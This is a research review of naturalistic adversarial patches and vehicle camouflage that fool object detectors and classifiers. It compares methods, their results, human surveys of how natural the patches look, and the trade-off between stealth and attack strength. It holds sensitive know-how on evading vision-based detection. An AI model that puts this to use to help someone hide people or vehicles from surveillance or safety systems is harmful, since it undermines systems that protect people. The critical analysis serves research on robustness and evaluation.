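| Texture | Inception-V3 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 74.36 | 40.62 | 73.51 | 71.91 |
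| Familiar picture, no attack | 59.87 | 50.00 | 47.87 | 75.07 |
| Full method | 39.86 | 30.18 | 32.49 | 55.42 |

On ResNet-152, the picture alone accounts for more than half of the drop. Compared with the picture, the attack causes a drop of 15 to 20 points on every classifier, which is more consistent than the drop from the original paint.

The physical test used printed stickers on a toy car, photographed 144 times from different directions and distances. The classifiers recognised the bare car in only 40 to 58 per cent of photographs and the stickered car in 28 to 34 per cent. The effect on detectors varied more, with precision falling from 93.75 to 54.86 per cent on Mask R-CNN but only from 100 to 92.36 per cent on YOLOv5.

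### Repainting the photograph

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* repaints the vehicle directly in a photograph, without a 3D model. Rendering normally takes place in a simulator with a few vehicle models and ready-made scenes, so a texture designed there may fail in real scenes. Editing works on any photograph in which someone has marked the vehicle's outline.

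The editor is Stable Diffusion with a ControlNet that the team trains in two stages. In the first stage, it learns to restyle vehicles without a detector, guided by the vehicle's brightness and a reference area that supplies the new look. The reference is either the strip of the photograph just around the vehicle or a concept common in that type of scene. For the second option, the team sorts the photographs into scene types with help from a language model and chooses a concept for each, such as sky for aircraft. Stable Diffusion then generates a picture of the concept.

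During training, the program adds noise to a photograph, estimates the clean picture from it in one step and computes

L = L_struct + α · L_style + β · L_background

L_struct is the average squared difference in brightness between the original and repainted vehicle, measured in the L channel of LAB, a colour system that separates brightness from hue and saturation. Without this term, vehicles lost their shape. The style term is simpler than a Gram matrix because it compares only the average response of each channel in the two areas. In the earlier example with brown and rough-edge channels, all three images have identical averages, so this loss in a single layer can't distinguish rough brown from smooth brown next to something rough. The background term, used only when the style comes from the surroundings, penalises errors in redrawing the rest of the photograph.

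The second stage adds a detector loss, which is low when the detector labels the vehicle as background, and a penalty on colour changes from the first stage. The first stage omits the detector loss because an untrained editor often fails to draw a vehicle in the right place. The detector then finds nothing there, so the loss would reward the failure.

The main results use AP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. LINZ is a set of aerial photographs from New Zealand, and ViTDet is a transformer-based detector. Each pair of numbers gives the score after the first stage, then after both stages.

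| Photographs and detector | Clean | Style from surroundings | Style from the scene type |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 92.4, then 18.3 | 77.2, then 27.5 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 85.2, then 13.7 | 52.9, then 11.1 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 67.2, then 15.0 | 65.1, then 16.6 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 73.6, then 19.2 | 72.1, then 12.5 |

The abstract reports a fall in AP50 of "more than 38%", which understates the effect. That figure is the method's smallest lead over competing restyling methods, 38.9 points, whereas AP50 falls by at least 69 points from its level on clean photographs. The competing methods, AdvCam and Diff-PGD, were at a disadvantage because they were designed to attack classifiers.

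Repainting alone accounts for part of the effect, and for about half of it on LINZ when the detector is ViTDet and the cars are styled after their scene type. The method also cut the share of LINZ images in which multimodal language models recognised a vehicle from 96.3 to about 11 per cent. This drop may be due to ordinary camouflage as much as to an adversarial effect, since the cars now match their surroundings.

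According to the paper, the method does not model 3D shape, materials or how the vehicle looks from another angle. Brightness in a single photograph depends on paint, shadow and shape together, so the program can't work out what paint would produce the edited picture. Taking the style from the surroundings also works less well in photographs taken from the ground, because the strip around a car may include distant and unrelated things.

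In the physical test, the team projected edited pictures onto 3D-printed vehicle models 18 centimetres long in a nearly dark room and photographed them from close to the projector. All 15 attacks succeeded, but the confidence thresholds were high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. Some vehicles still scored close to 0.55 or 0.71, so some of them might have counted as detected with a threshold of 0.5.

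### Rust, mud and a second camera

Some detectors combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one so they also work at night or in fog. A printed pattern that fools the ordinary camera may hardly show in infrared. Earlier attacks on both cameras used strong contrasts, such as black and white blocks, which people notice easily.

Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, instead make patches that imitate rust, dried mud or stains on the vehicle. A Gram-matrix style loss pulls the patch towards the chosen texture, and other terms keep it close to the colours and structure of the surface under it. A separate network, trained on paired photographs, predicts how the patch will look in infrared. The method, CamoShift, also moves the vehicle in the infrared image by cutting it out, filling the hole and pasting it back at most 12 to 48 pixels away in each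 direction, depending on its size. The detector then has to combine two images that show the vehicle in different places.

The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time in attacks on COMO, a detector that combines both images, using drone photographs. An attack succeeds only if the detector finds nothing at either the true or the shifted position. SSIM measures how similar the patched area is to the original.

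| Parts in use | Success | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Basic patch | 32.3% | 0.972 |
| With predicted infrared appearance | 53.1% | 0.892 |
| With camouflage | 44.2% | 0.937 |
| With the infrared shift | 60.2% | 0.923 |
| With automatic balancing of attack and appearance | 64.2% | 0.975 |

Camouflage lowered the success rate by 9 points, and the shift more than made up for the loss. But a sticker can't move a vehicle in an infrared image. Zhu and colleagues say the shift represents mismatches between cameras in moving scenes, for example from different exposure times. An attacker who controls only the patch can't choose the size or direction of such a mismatch. The 44.2 per cent is therefore a fairer estimate of what the camouflaged patch does by itself, though even that figure relies on a predicted infrared appearance. The paper's main experiments used edited versions of existing photographs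 and no printed patches.

### What rendering and editing assume

Rendering produces one texture that has to work from every direction and can be printed directly. But the attacker needs a 3D model that matches the real object, a realistic simulation of light and movement, and a good estimate of how colours print. The AdvCaT team photographed 729 printed colours on cloth to get that estimate. Omitting something important from the simulation can make the attack much less effective, as happened with the clothes designed without simulating deformation.

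Editing needs only photographs and outlines, and the results fit the light and background of each scene. But each photograph is edited separately, so the same side of a car can look different from one picture to the next, and someone who wanted to paint the car would have to reconcile the designs by hand. When the team pasted ten vehicles into new backgrounds, AP50 fell from 99.5 to 38.2, which supports the claim that one design can work across a whole type of scene. Each vehicle kept the same angle, however, so the test provides little evidence about a car that turns.

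The physical evidence for rendering is also much stronger, at least for clothing. People wore the printed garments and turned through a full circle, with random patterns as a control. The vehicle studies used stickers on a toy car and light on small models. None painted a full-sized car, where reflections, dirt and curved metal could weaken a pattern that works on a screen.

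## What studies with human viewers show

A naturalistic patch has to look ordinary to people, and only people can judge whether it does. Several teams have tested this with human viewers, mostly in short surveys. Viewers consistently found constrained patches more natural-looking than conventional ones, but the numbers differ widely between surveys, partly because viewers were given different tasks.

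| Study | What viewers saw | What they had to do | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | One whole photograph at a time | Say whether it was "natural and realistic" | Naturalness of an altered photograph |
| Hu and colleagues | Patches by themselves | Vote for each one that looked natural | Naturalness of the patch |
| *Diffusion to Confusion* | Patches by themselves, after some examples | Call each one natural or unnatural, then choose between pairs | Naturalness as the researchers defined it, then preference |
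| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* | Three edited versions of one vehicle | Choose the best match to a reference area | Fit |
| Li and colleagues | A car in a simulated street | Rate its naturalness from 1 to 5 | Naturalness and fit together |

### Natural or not

For AdvCam, Duan and colleagues collected 1,953 judgements from 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Viewers called AdvCam's images natural and realistic 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.0 per cent for a conventional patch and 77.3 per cent for faint noise. The published margins of 1.5 to 1.7 points are about one standard error for this many judgements, so AdvCam's lead over the conventional patch is far too large to be chance, but its 3.4-point lead over noise could easily be.

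That survey showed viewers only attack images, so without a score for untouched photographs, it is hard to judge AdvCam's 80.7 per cent. If viewers would have accepted 85 per cent of the originals, AdvCam's images did nearly as well as real ones. If they would have accepted 98 per cent, the attack caused viewers to reject AdvCam's images in about one judgement in six.

Hu and colleagues, who made the dog patch with a GAN, ran two surveys, each with a different group of 24 people. The first showed 15 patches in random order, three from the GAN and 12 from the conventional attacks of Thys and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. The second mixed six GAN patches with six real images. An image's naturalness score is the share of participants who voted for it.

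The paper gives the percentage of viewers who accepted each of six images as natural. Three GAN patches got 62.5, 66.7 and 75.0 per cent, and a real photograph of a dog got 100. The patch by Thys and colleagues got 8.3 per cent, but a conventional patch by Wu and colleagues got 50.0, perhaps because it looked like a painting. In the same survey, the GAN patch with 66.7 per cent got only four more votes than the patch by Wu and colleagues.

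For the latent diffusion patch, Chen and colleagues report a "visual subjectivity score" of 87.3 per cent, from two surveys of 30 people. The score is probably an average over several pictures, because 30 votes on a single picture could give 86.7 or 90 per cent but nothing in between. The 106 people who judged dual attention suppression had to recognise its picture as well as rate it. These are different tests, since a person can easily recognise a smiling face and still find it strange on a car.

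### The same method with two very different scores

Two years after the dog patch, Lin and colleagues showed GAN patches to a larger group of 114 people. Participants first saw several examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch, then judged a series of patches as natural or unnatural. The two teams' results are shown side by side below, in per cent.

| Image | Survey by Hu and colleagues | Survey by Lin and colleagues |
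|---|---|---|
| Conventional patch of Thys and colleagues | 8.3 | 2.63 |
| Legitimate adversarial patch (LAP) of Tan and colleagues | not included | 0.01 |
| GAN patch | 62.5 to 75.0 | 14.03 |
| Diffusion patch | not included | 69.29 |
| Real image | 100 | 99.99 |

The GAN method fell from about two thirds to one seventh. Small samples are an obvious suspect, so it is worth working out how much they could explain. Suppose that 16 of 24 people vote for a patch, which is the 66.7 per cent case. If p is the share of votes, n is the number of people and z is 1.96, the 95 per cent range for the share in a larger population of similar people is

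(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.667 and n = 24, this gives (0.747 ± 0.205) / 1.160, or about 47 to 82 per cent. This range includes the scores of the other two GAN patches and the 50.0 per cent for Wu and colleagues' patch, so a survey of 24 people is too small to rank the four.

But the range ends well below 14 per cent. In a sample of 114 people, 14.03 per cent is also 16 votes, and the same formula gives a range of 9 to 22 per cent. The two ranges are far apart, so something other than the small sample must account for most of the gap.

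The choice of patch is one possible explanation. The shares for Thys and colleagues, the GAN and the diffusion model correspond to 3, 16 and 79 votes out of 114, which suggests that each method had a single image in this part of the survey. (The 0.01 and 99.99 can't be shares of 114 people and presumably stand for 0 and 100.) The GAN search produces a different picture for every detector and starting vector, and some are much more distorted than others, so the method's score would depend heavily on which picture was shown. The same applies to the diffusion patch's 69.29 per cent.

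The other pictures in a survey could also affect how natural a GAN patch looks. In the first survey by Hu and colleagues, 12 of the 15 patches were conventional, and a slightly distorted dog probably looks natural beside them. Lin and colleagues compared the GAN patch with a diffusion picture and a real one. However, one GAN patch still got 62.5 per cent in the survey where half the images were real, which weakens this explanation.

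Lin and colleagues first showed participants examples of what they counted as natural, whereas Hu and colleagues asked participants to vote for whatever looked natural to them. Participants who have just seen such examples may adopt a stricter standard, and if the examples resemble the researcher's own patches, that standard will favour those patches. The scores for the conventional patch and the real image can't be used to detect such a shift, since nearly everyone rejects the conventional patch and accepts the real image under any standard. People may also have become harder to impress between 2021 and 2023, as better generated pictures became common.

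The two surveys don't provide enough information to separate these causes. A cheap study that showed one group of people the same set of patches with and without the examples would settle part of the question. Until then, naturalness scores can only be compared within the same survey.

### Choosing between pictures

In the other half of their survey, Lin and colleagues showed people a diffusion patch beside a GAN patch made for the same detector and asked which was more natural. This comparison avoids the problem that people have different standards for calling a picture natural.

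| Detector | Share preferring the diffusion patch |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 85.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 92.1% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64.0% |
| YOLOv4 | 93.0% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 86.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.0% |

This is better evidence that the diffusion patches look more natural, because the result holds for six pairs instead of one. More than a third of participants preferred the GAN's picture for two of the detectors, but only 7 per cent did for YOLOv4, which also supports the suspicion about the choice of patch. When participants ranked three patches at a time in a further test, some put the diffusion patch above a real image.

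*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* asked viewers which of three methods made a repainted vehicle best match a reference area. When the style came from the vehicle's surroundings, viewers chose the paper's new method 53.1 per cent of the time, Diff-PGD 36.5 per cent and AdvCam 10.4 per cent. When it came from a concept typical of the scene, the shares were 85.3, 11.7 and 3.0 per cent. Guessing would give each method a third. On the aerial photographs, the version of the new method that used the surroundings did no better than Diff-PGD. Because viewers had to pick one method even if all the pictures looked odd, these results don't show whether any of the repainted vehicles looked natural.

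The second study asked about fit and naturalness together, and compared the full method with weakened variants of itself. Viewers chose the full method 71.4 per cent of the time on aerial photographs and 94.6 per cent on the others. The team left out earlier attacks because those also differ in how well they preserve the vehicle's shape, which would influence the answers. That is a sound reason, and the result shows that the style and background terms improve the picture. But viewers could not choose the unedited vehicle in either study, so the results don't show whether anyone would take the repainted one for an ordinary car.

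### Cars in a driving simulator

Li and colleagues built a dataset called Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) to compare attacks under the same conditions. They used the CARLA simulator to render cars in seven versions. One was clean, one had an ordinary painted design, and the other five each carried a published attack: AdvCam, UPC, dual attention suppression, CAMOU (a camouflage for vehicles) or MeshAdv (an attack based on 3D meshes). They rendered every version against 2 backgrounds, in 2 kinds of light, from 8 vertical and 4 horizontal angles and at 3 distances, for a total of 2,688 images.

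The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. Each saw 320 images on a laptop-sized screen. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in each image, and they then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each image received about 15 ratings, with at least ten left after quality checks.

The most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, while clean cars averaged 3.93. Even clean cars scored about a point below the maximum, probably because the simulator doesn't look quite real. The 1.16-point gap is between the attack and bare cars. A car with an ordinary painted design is a fairer control for an attack meant to pass as decoration, since some viewers may dislike pictures on cars.

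AdvCam did far worse in the simulator than its 80.7 per cent in the survey by Duan and colleagues would suggest. Both results can be right, because the researchers again chose to show viewers different things. In the survey, each object took its new texture from another photograph of the same kind of object, such as a mailbox styled after another mailbox. In the simulator, AdvCam put a cartoon character on a car.

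Viewing conditions affected naturalness ratings more than the picture on the car did. Changing the picture to a cat improved the ratings by at most 8 per cent, while changing the angle, distance or light improved them by up to 34.73 per cent. Attacks looked most natural from far away, in bright light, from level with the car and at a horizontal angle of 90 degrees. Neither the background nor the network the attacker had targeted made a detectable difference.

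The conditions also affected some attacks more than others, so AdvCam overtook UPC at 10 metres and at horizontal angles of 135 and 180 degrees. A team that tested only one view could therefore honestly report either attack as the winner, depending on the view. Li and colleagues recommend testing several views. Only five of the 20 papers that claimed a natural or stealthy attack included an experiment with human participants.

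Eye tracking showed that people gave lower ratings when their gaze was concentrated in a small area and when more of it fell on the vehicle. Dual attention suppression is meant to escape human attention, but people's gaze on it was no different from their gaze on the other attacks. This finding is more credible because three of the researchers behind PAN had also worked on dual attention suppression. The link between gaze and ratings doesn't show which causes the other. A strange pattern may draw the eye, or someone who already suspects a pattern may stare at it to decide on a rating.

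### Would anyone notice without being asked?

Everyone in these studies knew they were judging how pictures looked. None of the studies tested whether people who haven't been told to look would notice the patch in a real place, which matters more than any naturalness score to an attacker who wants to be inconspicuous.

Survey scores may understate how well a patch works in the street, because participants who are looking for flaws will find some that a passer-by would miss. They may also overstate it, because most of the patch surveys show a cropped picture on a screen, without the size and setting that could make the patch stand out. The gaze data from PAN come closest to a test of attention, but the participants had been told to rate the images and had seen hundreds of cars by the end.

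A direct test would not be difficult. Someone could walk down a corridor past other people, wearing either the patch, an ordinary printed dog of the same size, a conventional patch or a plain shirt. A researcher further on would ask those people what they remembered about the wearer, and only then whether anything had seemed suspicious. The ordinary printed dog is the essential control, because people notice ordinary shirts too.

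Such a test needs more people than the surveys, which had 24 each. Suppose that 10 per cent of passers-by remember the ordinary dog and 25 per cent remember the patch. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researcher needs roughly 100 people for each shirt. With 24 for each, the expected counts are about two for the dog and six for the patch, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

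### Scores without viewers

Surveys are slow, so researchers would like a program that predicts how people would rate an image. Li and colleagues trained one on the PAN ratings. It compares an image's features with a learned example for each of the five rating levels and outputs a probability for each level. One training term brings these probabilities closer to the distribution of human ratings, and another brings the areas that the network relies on closer to the areas where people looked.

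Learning the spread of ratings makes sense because an average hides disagreement. An image that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that 40 per cent of people rate 1, 40 per cent rate 5, and the rest rate 2 or 4 in equal numbers. The second image is the sort of patch that some people accept as art and others reject.

The table shows how closely several measures' rankings of the images match the ranking from human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The real images are 504 photographs that the team collected and had people rate in the same way. SSIM and LPIPS measure how similar an image is to its original. E-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS meant to be harder to fool, and HyperIQA is an existing network for assessing image quality, here retrained on PAN.

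| Measure | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| E-LPIPS | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Network by Li and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The new network is only slightly better than HyperIQA, so most of its advantage over the similarity measures probably comes from learning from human ratings. On real photographs, its scores agree only loosely with people's. The values for LPIPS and E-LPIPS change sign between the two columns, so neither measure is useful as a general guide. Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to judge naturalness in the physical world, though they consider SSIM the best existing measure if nothing else is available. They suspect that adversarial patterns corrupt the features that such measures rely on. AdvART's SSIM of 0.95 therefore shows that the patch stayed close to its artwork,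 but it is weak evidence of how natural people would find it.

CLIP similarity has a related weakness, because it tracks the subject of a picture and not how natural it looks. Lin and colleagues used it to check image quality and content automatically, by comparing each finished patch with its first version. At high noise levels, their method produced good-looking pictures that had drifted away from the original subject, and these got low similarity scores.

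*SeamCam* (Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how well animals are camouflaged in photographs. The program gives a detector the species name, and the detector proposes up to seven regions where the animal might be. The program then tries every combination of these regions and keeps the one that best overlaps the animal's true outline. The score is 1 minus that overlap, so a high score means the animal is hard to find.

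For example, suppose an animal covers 100 pixels. One region contains 40 of them and nothing else, another contains 30 others plus 10 pixels of background, and a third contains 50 pixels of background. The first region's overlap is 40 / 100, or 0.40. The first two together have an overlap of 70 / 110, or 0.64, and adding the third lowers this to 70 / 160, or 0.44. The best overlap is 0.64, so the score is 0.36.

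To test the SeamCam score, the team had 94 people make 2,390 comparisons between two photographs and pick the better-camouflaged animal. SeamCam matched the majority's choice 78.82 per cent of the time. An earlier measure, CamOT, which compares the features of the animal with those of its background, matched it about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. SeamCam's agreement stayed between 77 and 80 per cent when the team replaced the detector with others. However, the difference between two scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how strongly people agreed, so the score can be used to tell which of two animals is better hidden but not by how much.

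SeamCam is difficult to apply to adversarial patches because it relies on a detector, which a patch might fool. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues call the score "model-relative", which is reasonable for animals, since they did not evolve to fool Grounding DINO, the detector used. But if the detector proposes no region that overlaps a person in a patterned shirt, the score is 1, the value for perfect camouflage, even if people can easily see the person. Using a different detector from the one under attack would reduce the problem, but patches often transfer between detectors. SeamCam also measures how hard the whole object is to find, which is relevant to a car painted to match a field but not to a shirt whose wearer has no need to hide from people.

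Any automatic score becomes less trustworthy once someone optimises for it. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues trained one image generator guided by CamOT and another guided by SeamCam, and each did better than the other on the score that guided it (0.435 against 0.414 on CamOT, and 0.381 against 0.300 on SeamCam). An attacker who added a naturalness score to a patch's objective would run the same risk, and would need human viewers to find out whether the patch had become more natural or only scored higher.

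## The trade-off between natural appearance and attack strength

Viewers accept patches constrained to look natural more readily than conventional ones, but the constraint may weaken the attack. Researchers often describe this loss as unavoidable. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on traffic-sign attacks, calls the trade-off inherent because the content, size and placement that best fool a model also make a patch easy to notice. Hu and colleagues, who made the dog patch with a GAN, also call it inevitable.

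### Two arguments for a trade-off

The argument of Hu and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An attack works by finding distortions that make a detector respond strongly, although nobody intended it to.
2. Detectors should ignore distortions that don't change what an object is, and training on large collections of photographs already teaches them to ignore most of the distortions that occur naturally.
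3. Making a patch more natural brings it closer to the distortions that the detector has learned to ignore.
4. A more natural patch is therefore a weaker one.

A simpler argument needs no facts about detectors. Let A be the set of all images of a given size, N the smaller set of those that look natural, and L(P) the average person score that the detector gives when people wear patch P. Then

min over N of L(P) ≥ min over A of L(P)

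because the best natural patch is also a member of A. The same holds for any other restriction, such as a tighter bound on a latent vector or a smaller permitted distance from a picture.

This inequality must hold, but it allows the two minima to be equal. If many very different patches hide a person completely, one of them may look natural. The inequality also applies only to the detector and photographs used in the search, so a restricted patch may still transfer better to other detectors. It compares the best possible patches, while papers report the patches that a search found.

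### Do detectors ignore natural images?

The second premise is that detectors ignore most natural distortions, but an attacker needs only one that they don't ignore. Ordinary pictures are usually weak patches, as the premise implies, so the attacker searches the generator for an unusual picture that makes a strong one.

At least for image classifiers, some attacks look natural and are still strong. *NatADiff* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards images on the border between the true class and a wrong one, and reports that the results transfer very well between models. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two other attacks, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool, that change only the colours of a photograph, within realistic limits. Models that had learned to ignore natural variation would not make these mistakes. However, when the guidance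 in NatADiff was stronger, some images contained an object of the wrong class, so the classifier's answer was partly right. These attacks also change the whole image, while a patch can change much less of it.

The third premise confuses a natural picture with a natural distortion of a person. Detectors learn to find people in creased clothes, odd poses and bad light because training photographs include them, but few of those photographs show a person with a large picture of a dog's face across the chest. A detector trained on COCO also isn't trained to ignore the dog, because "dog" is one of the 80 classes it must report. A patch can therefore look natural to a person and still be very different from anything the detector has learned to ignore.

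The argument gives good reason to expect a typical natural picture to be a weak patch, but it doesn't show that the strongest natural patch is weak or that every gain in naturalness reduces attack strength.

### What a search actually finds

Even where a restriction does make the best possible patch weaker, the patch that the search finds may be stronger. Write m(S) for the lowest score that any patch in a set S could reach, and s(S) for how far above it the search stops. The difference between the patches that the two searches find is then

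[m(N) − m(A)] + [s(N) − s(A)]

By the inequality above, the first bracket is never negative. The second can be negative because a small set is often easier to search. Suppose the lowest achievable AP is 2 among all images and 8 among natural ones, but the pixel search stops 20 points above its minimum and the natural search only 5 points above. The resulting patches have APs of 22 and 13, so the natural patch is the stronger attack.

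Pixel searches can end before they find the strongest patch. According to *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), a single patch took about 3.5 hours on a fast graphics card, and a different optimiser, learning rate or range of patch sizes could have produced a stronger one. Hu and colleagues say in a footnote that they optimised their GAN patches further after the first version of their paper.

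Restricting how a patch can look can make it a stronger attack. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built patches from superpixels, small regions of uniform colour whose boundaries change during training. Two of these patches lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 16.28 and 22.23, compared with 24.97 for the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues. Every superpixel patch is also a possible conventional patch, so a perfect search over individual pixels would have done at least as well. Bagley and colleagues suggest that uniform regions survive resizing better than fine speckle. They also tried many numbers of superpixels, so part of the advantage may come from choosing good runs. Removing the conventional patch's printability penalty gave the search more freedom but made the patch much weaker, with an AP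 of 44.60.

Superpixel patches don't look natural, but there is similar evidence for patches made with a GAN. *DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that made the dog patch, compared the GAN search with T-SEA, a conventional attack, using the same patch sizes and positions. Across six detectors and two sets of photographs, the GAN patch was stronger in six of the twelve comparisons, T-SEA was stronger in five, and one was a tie. T-SEA's design favours transfer to other detectors, which may have made it weaker here.

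Their timings on YOLOv5s suggest why the GAN can produce the stronger patch. The GAN's patch lowered the detector's AP to 39.8 after one hour and hardly improved in the next seven. The T-SEA patch lowered it to 53.0 after 2.7 hours and 47.9 after 21.6. An attacker with only a few hours would therefore get the stronger patch from the GAN.

### Changing one setting

Within one method, there is a trade-off if changing a single setting, with everything else kept the same, makes a patch look better but work less well. Hu and colleagues tried to measure this kind of trade-off. They took five GAN patches whose latent vectors differed in the size of their largest coordinate, asked ten people to rank them by naturalness, and compared each patch's average rank with its mAP on YOLOv4-tiny. The less natural patches were stronger.

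Two orderings of five items match exactly by chance only once in 120 times, so a consistent pattern would be unlikely to be an accident. But ranks don't show how much the patches differ in naturalness. Ten people could rank five convincing dogs as easily as a series that runs from a convincing dog to a smear, so the result doesn't show how much naturalness is lost per point of mAP. The patches also differ in more than the size of their vectors, since the starting vector alone can change this method's scores by several points.

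Other methods also trade attack strength for natural appearance. In *MVPatch*, raising the weight on appearance from 1 to 3 raised the paper's naturalness score from 35.59 to 81.01 but weakened the attack. Twenty participants generally found patches with scores above 75 more natural, a score the method reached at a weight of 2.5. They saw little improvement beyond that, so a higher weight would weaken the attack for almost no gain in naturalness. Wang and colleagues tested different limits on how far BadPatch may move its latent values and chose 0.5 for a similar reason.

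DynamicPAE makes the setting adjustable after training. Its network receives a view of the scene and a weight λ between 0 and 1, and produces a patch in one pass. During training the program minimises

λ · L_attack + (1 − λ) · α · L_visible

where L_visible measures how much the patch changes the picture, and α is a balancing factor that the program adjusts by itself. A quarter of each training batch uses λ = 0, another quarter uses λ = 1, and the rest use random values, so the network learns the whole range. The DynamicPAE team could then trace a curve of strength against distortion from a single trained network, using eleven values of λ. On RT-DETR with COCO photographs, raising λ from 0.8 to 1 lowered AP from 75.6 to 57.3 and raised the LPIPS distance from the original image from 0.010 to 0.016.

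This is the clearest measurement of a trade-off within one method, but it measures how visible the patch is rather than how natural it looks. A patch scores well by resembling whatever it covers, so a realistic picture of a dog on a plain shirt would score badly. The attack also needs a screen because the patch changes with the scene.

Attack strength can change abruptly as an attacker loosens the limits on a patch's appearance. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks models that steer robots from camera images and instructions. It keeps every pixel of a patch within a distance ε of its starting value and then widens ε. The attack switched from failure to success at a sharp threshold, and a greyscale patch needed about twice the ε of a coloured one. Bagley and colleagues found a similar jump at about 1,000 superpixels. Patches with fewer had little effect, and adding more brought no further gain. An attacker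 well above such a threshold can make a patch look better with almost no loss of strength, but just above it a small change can remove nearly all of the strength. The diffusion patch of Lin and colleagues seems to have been in a range where appearance had little effect on strength, since dropping the prompt spoiled its appearance for almost no gain in strength.

### Comparing different methods

Comparing methods doesn't isolate how much attack strength a patch loses by looking natural, because the methods also differ in generator, training detector, patch size and computing time. The table gives mAP on INRIA, as reported by Hu and colleagues and in *Diffusion to Confusion*, for the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues and for GAN and diffusion patches made for each detector.

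| Detector | Conventional | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 11.62 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 28.53 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 10.02 | 8.31 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 14.47 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25 | 8.67 | 8.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 42.47 | 37.81 |

The conventional patch beats the GAN patch on all six detectors and the diffusion patch on four, despite a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues note that it was trained only on YOLOv2, while the GAN and diffusion results use a separate patch for each detector. In the AdvLogo tests, a conventional patch made for Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's mAP to 8.62, so the true gap there is probably far wider than the table shows.

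Lin and colleagues also tested patches on nine detectors. Random noise of the same size gave a mean mAP of 72.78. The conventional patch, optimised without any constraint on appearance, lowered this by 52.92 points to 19.86. The GAN patch lowered it by 35.79 points to 36.99, so it kept roughly 68 per cent of the conventional patch's effect. The percentages in the last column are calculated the same way.

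| Patch | Trained on | Mean mAP | Share of conventional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 72.78 | 0% |
| Unoptimised generated picture | – | 66.21 | 12% |
| Diffusion | YOLOv2 | 41.18 | 60% |
| Diffusion | YOLOv4-tiny | 38.35 | 65% |
| GAN | YOLOv4-tiny | 36.99 | 68% |
| Diffusion | All nine detectors | 32.35 | 76% |
| Conventional | YOLOv2 | 19.86 | 100% |

The 76 per cent figure for diffusion comes from a patch trained on every detector in the test, whereas the GAN and conventional patches were each trained on one. The results therefore don't establish that diffusion keeps more strength than a GAN, or that naturalistic patches generally keep two thirds to three quarters of a conventional patch's strength. When both naturalistic patches were trained on YOLOv4-tiny, the GAN patch was slightly stronger. When the diffusion and conventional patches were both trained on YOLOv2,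 the diffusion patch kept only 60 per cent of the conventional patch's strength.

The share is much higher if each detector faces the diffusion patch made for it. The mean mAP is then 21.09, and the patches achieve 98 per cent of the conventional effect, although a fair test would also give the conventional attack nine patches. Changing only the training conditions can therefore raise the share from 60 to 98 per cent. In the defence benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the gap before any defence was even wider.

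The conventional patch's reported strength also varies between papers. Hu and colleagues give it an AP of 2.13 on YOLOv2, but MohajerAnsari and colleagues list its original published result as 25.5, and Bagley and colleagues measured 24.97. Patch size is a likely cause, since small changes in size have large effects, but the papers may also have pasted or scored the patches differently. The spread is larger than the GAN's disadvantage on any of the six detectors.

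Copying results from one paper to another hides this problem. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that the conventional patch beats the GAN patch on all eight detectors. But five of its GAN scores are identical to those of Hu and colleagues, and four of its conventional scores match the AdvLogo paper's, which came from a different test. This comparison is therefore weak evidence for the trade-off, though its conclusion may be right.

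### A better generator can improve both

The diffusion patches were stronger than the GAN patches against all six detectors in the first table, and in every pairing most viewers also found them more natural. The largest gains in strength were 6.4 points on YOLOv3 and 8.2 points on YOLOv4, and for both detectors more than 90 per cent of viewers preferred the diffusion patch. The gains on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny were under half a point, too small to mean much.

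This result is compatible with a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength within each method. A diffusion model can draw far more pictures that people accept as natural than BigGAN can, so the search has more natural candidates. The result fits less well with the argument of Hu and colleagues, who link strength to naturalness itself, whichever generator made the picture.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues, by contrast, call the trade-off "evident". BigGAN made their most natural flowers, and two of its three patches were slightly weaker than DCGAN's, leaving mAP a little higher. But mAP was nearly the same with any of these patches as with a black square. Measured by AP for people, the same two BigGAN patches were stronger than DCGAN's, though still weaker than the conventional patch.

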